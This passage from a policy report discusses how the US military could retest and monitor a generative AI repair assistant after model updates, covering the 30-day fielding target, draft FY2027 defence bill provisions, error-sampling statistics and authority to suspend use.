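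New questions may be harder than the ones they replace, so a fall in the total score doesn't prove that the assistant got worse. Testers can check whether it did by running the old version on the new questions too. They need access to the old version to do this, so the army should require it in the contract.

### Thirty days to field a new model

Retesting takes time, but the Department of Defense wants to field new models quickly. In its strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) directs CDAO to arrange deliveries from suppliers so that the latest models can be deployed "within 30 days of public release", and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The memorandum also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding, and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. The board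 could presumably waive the department's own test instructions, but not the assessment framework that Congress ordered in section 1533.

The memorandum doesn't say how long a test should take, and operational tests vary too much in size to have a standard length. A full test of the maintenance assistant would take an estimated 30 working days, or six weeks. Three experts who need half an hour per question could write 400 questions in about nine working days, and two experts could score the 1,200 answers in four. The crossover trial would take 12 days in a workshop with room for four mechanics at a time, if each repair took an hour. Analysis and writing would take another five days. There are only about 21 working days in 30 calendar days, and the supplier's product also has to pass security checks in that time.

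A retest that reuses most of the questions and skips the trial would take roughly two weeks, so it could fit in the time available. Testers could start sooner if suppliers gave them access before public release. The department's experience with new suppliers is less encouraging. ChatGPT took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil after OpenAI announced it, although a first deployment naturally takes longer than an update.

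There are good reasons to want new models quickly, since they are often more capable and may fix a known weakness. But the instruction only requires that deployment within 30 days be possible, so every tool doesn't have to switch. GenAI.mil could offer a new model for drafting letters while the workshops keep the tested version for repair instructions until the retest is complete.

### Proposals for fiscal 2027

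A House subcommittee's May 2026 draft proposed putting the same target into law. The draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has three relevant sections.

Section 1512 would have CDAO create a framework for deploying AI on department-wide platforms, with a target of deployment within 30 days of public availability. CDAO would keep a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status, and report to Congress each year on progress towards the target. The framework would have to comply with all applicable test requirements, but DOT&E's AI manual excludes generative models, which weakens that safeguard. Section 1512 also describes security testing in much more detail than testing for accuracy.

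Section 1501 would set up a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include events that caused unintended harm and events that could have done so under reasonably foreseeable circumstances. A mechanic who noticed a wrong torque value before using it could therefore report it. An official would decide whether each report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response, and could coordinate retesting or restrictions on use for the latter two. After a department-wide problem, the official would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before use continued. The section would protect people who report in good faith from retaliation.

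Section 1513 would require policies for AI that influences decisions about the use of force, including procedures for fielding a system quickly after a material change to its software, model, data or operational context. The section wouldn't apply to an assistant that looks up vehicle parts such as wheel nuts.

The House passed its defence bill on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate released versions that day. Whether the three AI proposals survived is unconfirmed, so a programme office should check the final law before relying on them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability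 of annual reports, which may matter now that the department has stopped publishing its weapons testing reports.

A bipartisan Senate bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If contractors had to report changes to their models, testers would know when to retest.

### Monitoring in service

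Even without an update, results can go out of date as manuals and users change. The most direct check is for experts to review a random sample of answers. Suppose 2% of repair instructions are normally wrong, experts review 100 a month, and six or more errors raise an alarm. False alarms would occur in fewer than 2% of months, but if the error rate rose to 5%, the reviews would detect the rise in only 38% of months. Reviewing 300 a month, with an alarm at 12 or more errors, would detect it in about 82%.

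Officials had counted 378 AI uses by February. Reviewing 300 answers a month for each use would take about 35 full-time reviewers. Oliverio reported that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three posts by then, so the units that use the systems would have to do most of the reviewing.

User reports cost less and can reveal problems that nobody thought to sample. A button beside each answer could send the question, the answer, the cited page and the system version to the programme office. A fall in the number of reports is hard to interpret, because the assistant may have improved or mechanics may have stopped reporting problems. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1* includes a proposal for CDAO to report on ways to gather workforce input during and after AI deployment.

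Testers can use automatic alarms to monitor for drift between reviews. The alarms might track how often the assistant refuses, how often it cites a withdrawn manual and how many questions mention unfamiliar vehicles. Every night, the harness could also rerun 50 questions that the assistant has always answered correctly. Two or three errors would suggest that something had changed, perhaps because the supplier had altered the model without notice. These alarms show testers where to look, but an expert still has to decide whether the answers are wrong.

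Somebody must also have the authority to stop a model's use. A workshop supervisor could suspend repair instructions as soon as an expert confirmed a dangerous answer, and only the maintenance commander could restore them, after a retest. The workshops would need current manuals to use in the meantime. GAO says that CDAO has principal responsibility for AI deployment at department level and also oversees its responsible use. Since the January strategy requires CDAO to report on deployment speed every month, somebody outside that office should also be able to order a withdrawal.

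### What monitoring misses

Like mechanics, reviewers who check only the cited page will miss errors that come from citing the wrong manual, so they have to find the right page themselves.

A random sample usually misses rare errors. If one repair answer in 10,000 is fatally wrong, a brigade that asks 1,000 repair questions a month will receive a fatally wrong answer about every ten months. A random review of 300 answers from the month it arrives has a 30% chance of including it.

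Records of the assistant's answers also don't show what happened to the vehicle. A mechanic may misapply a correct instruction, or gradually forget how to work without the assistant. Usage figures don't reveal these problems either, because people will keep using an assistant whose errors they don't notice. Yet the Department of War strategy bases future funding for AI projects mainly on usage and mission impact.

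Monitoring finds errors only after people have received the answers. If mechanics received 1,000 repair instructions in the month before a review, 5% were wrong, and the mechanics caught three quarters of the errors, about a dozen wrong ones would still reach vehicles. Workshops therefore need to record which answers mechanics used on which vehicle, so that they can recheck the repairs.
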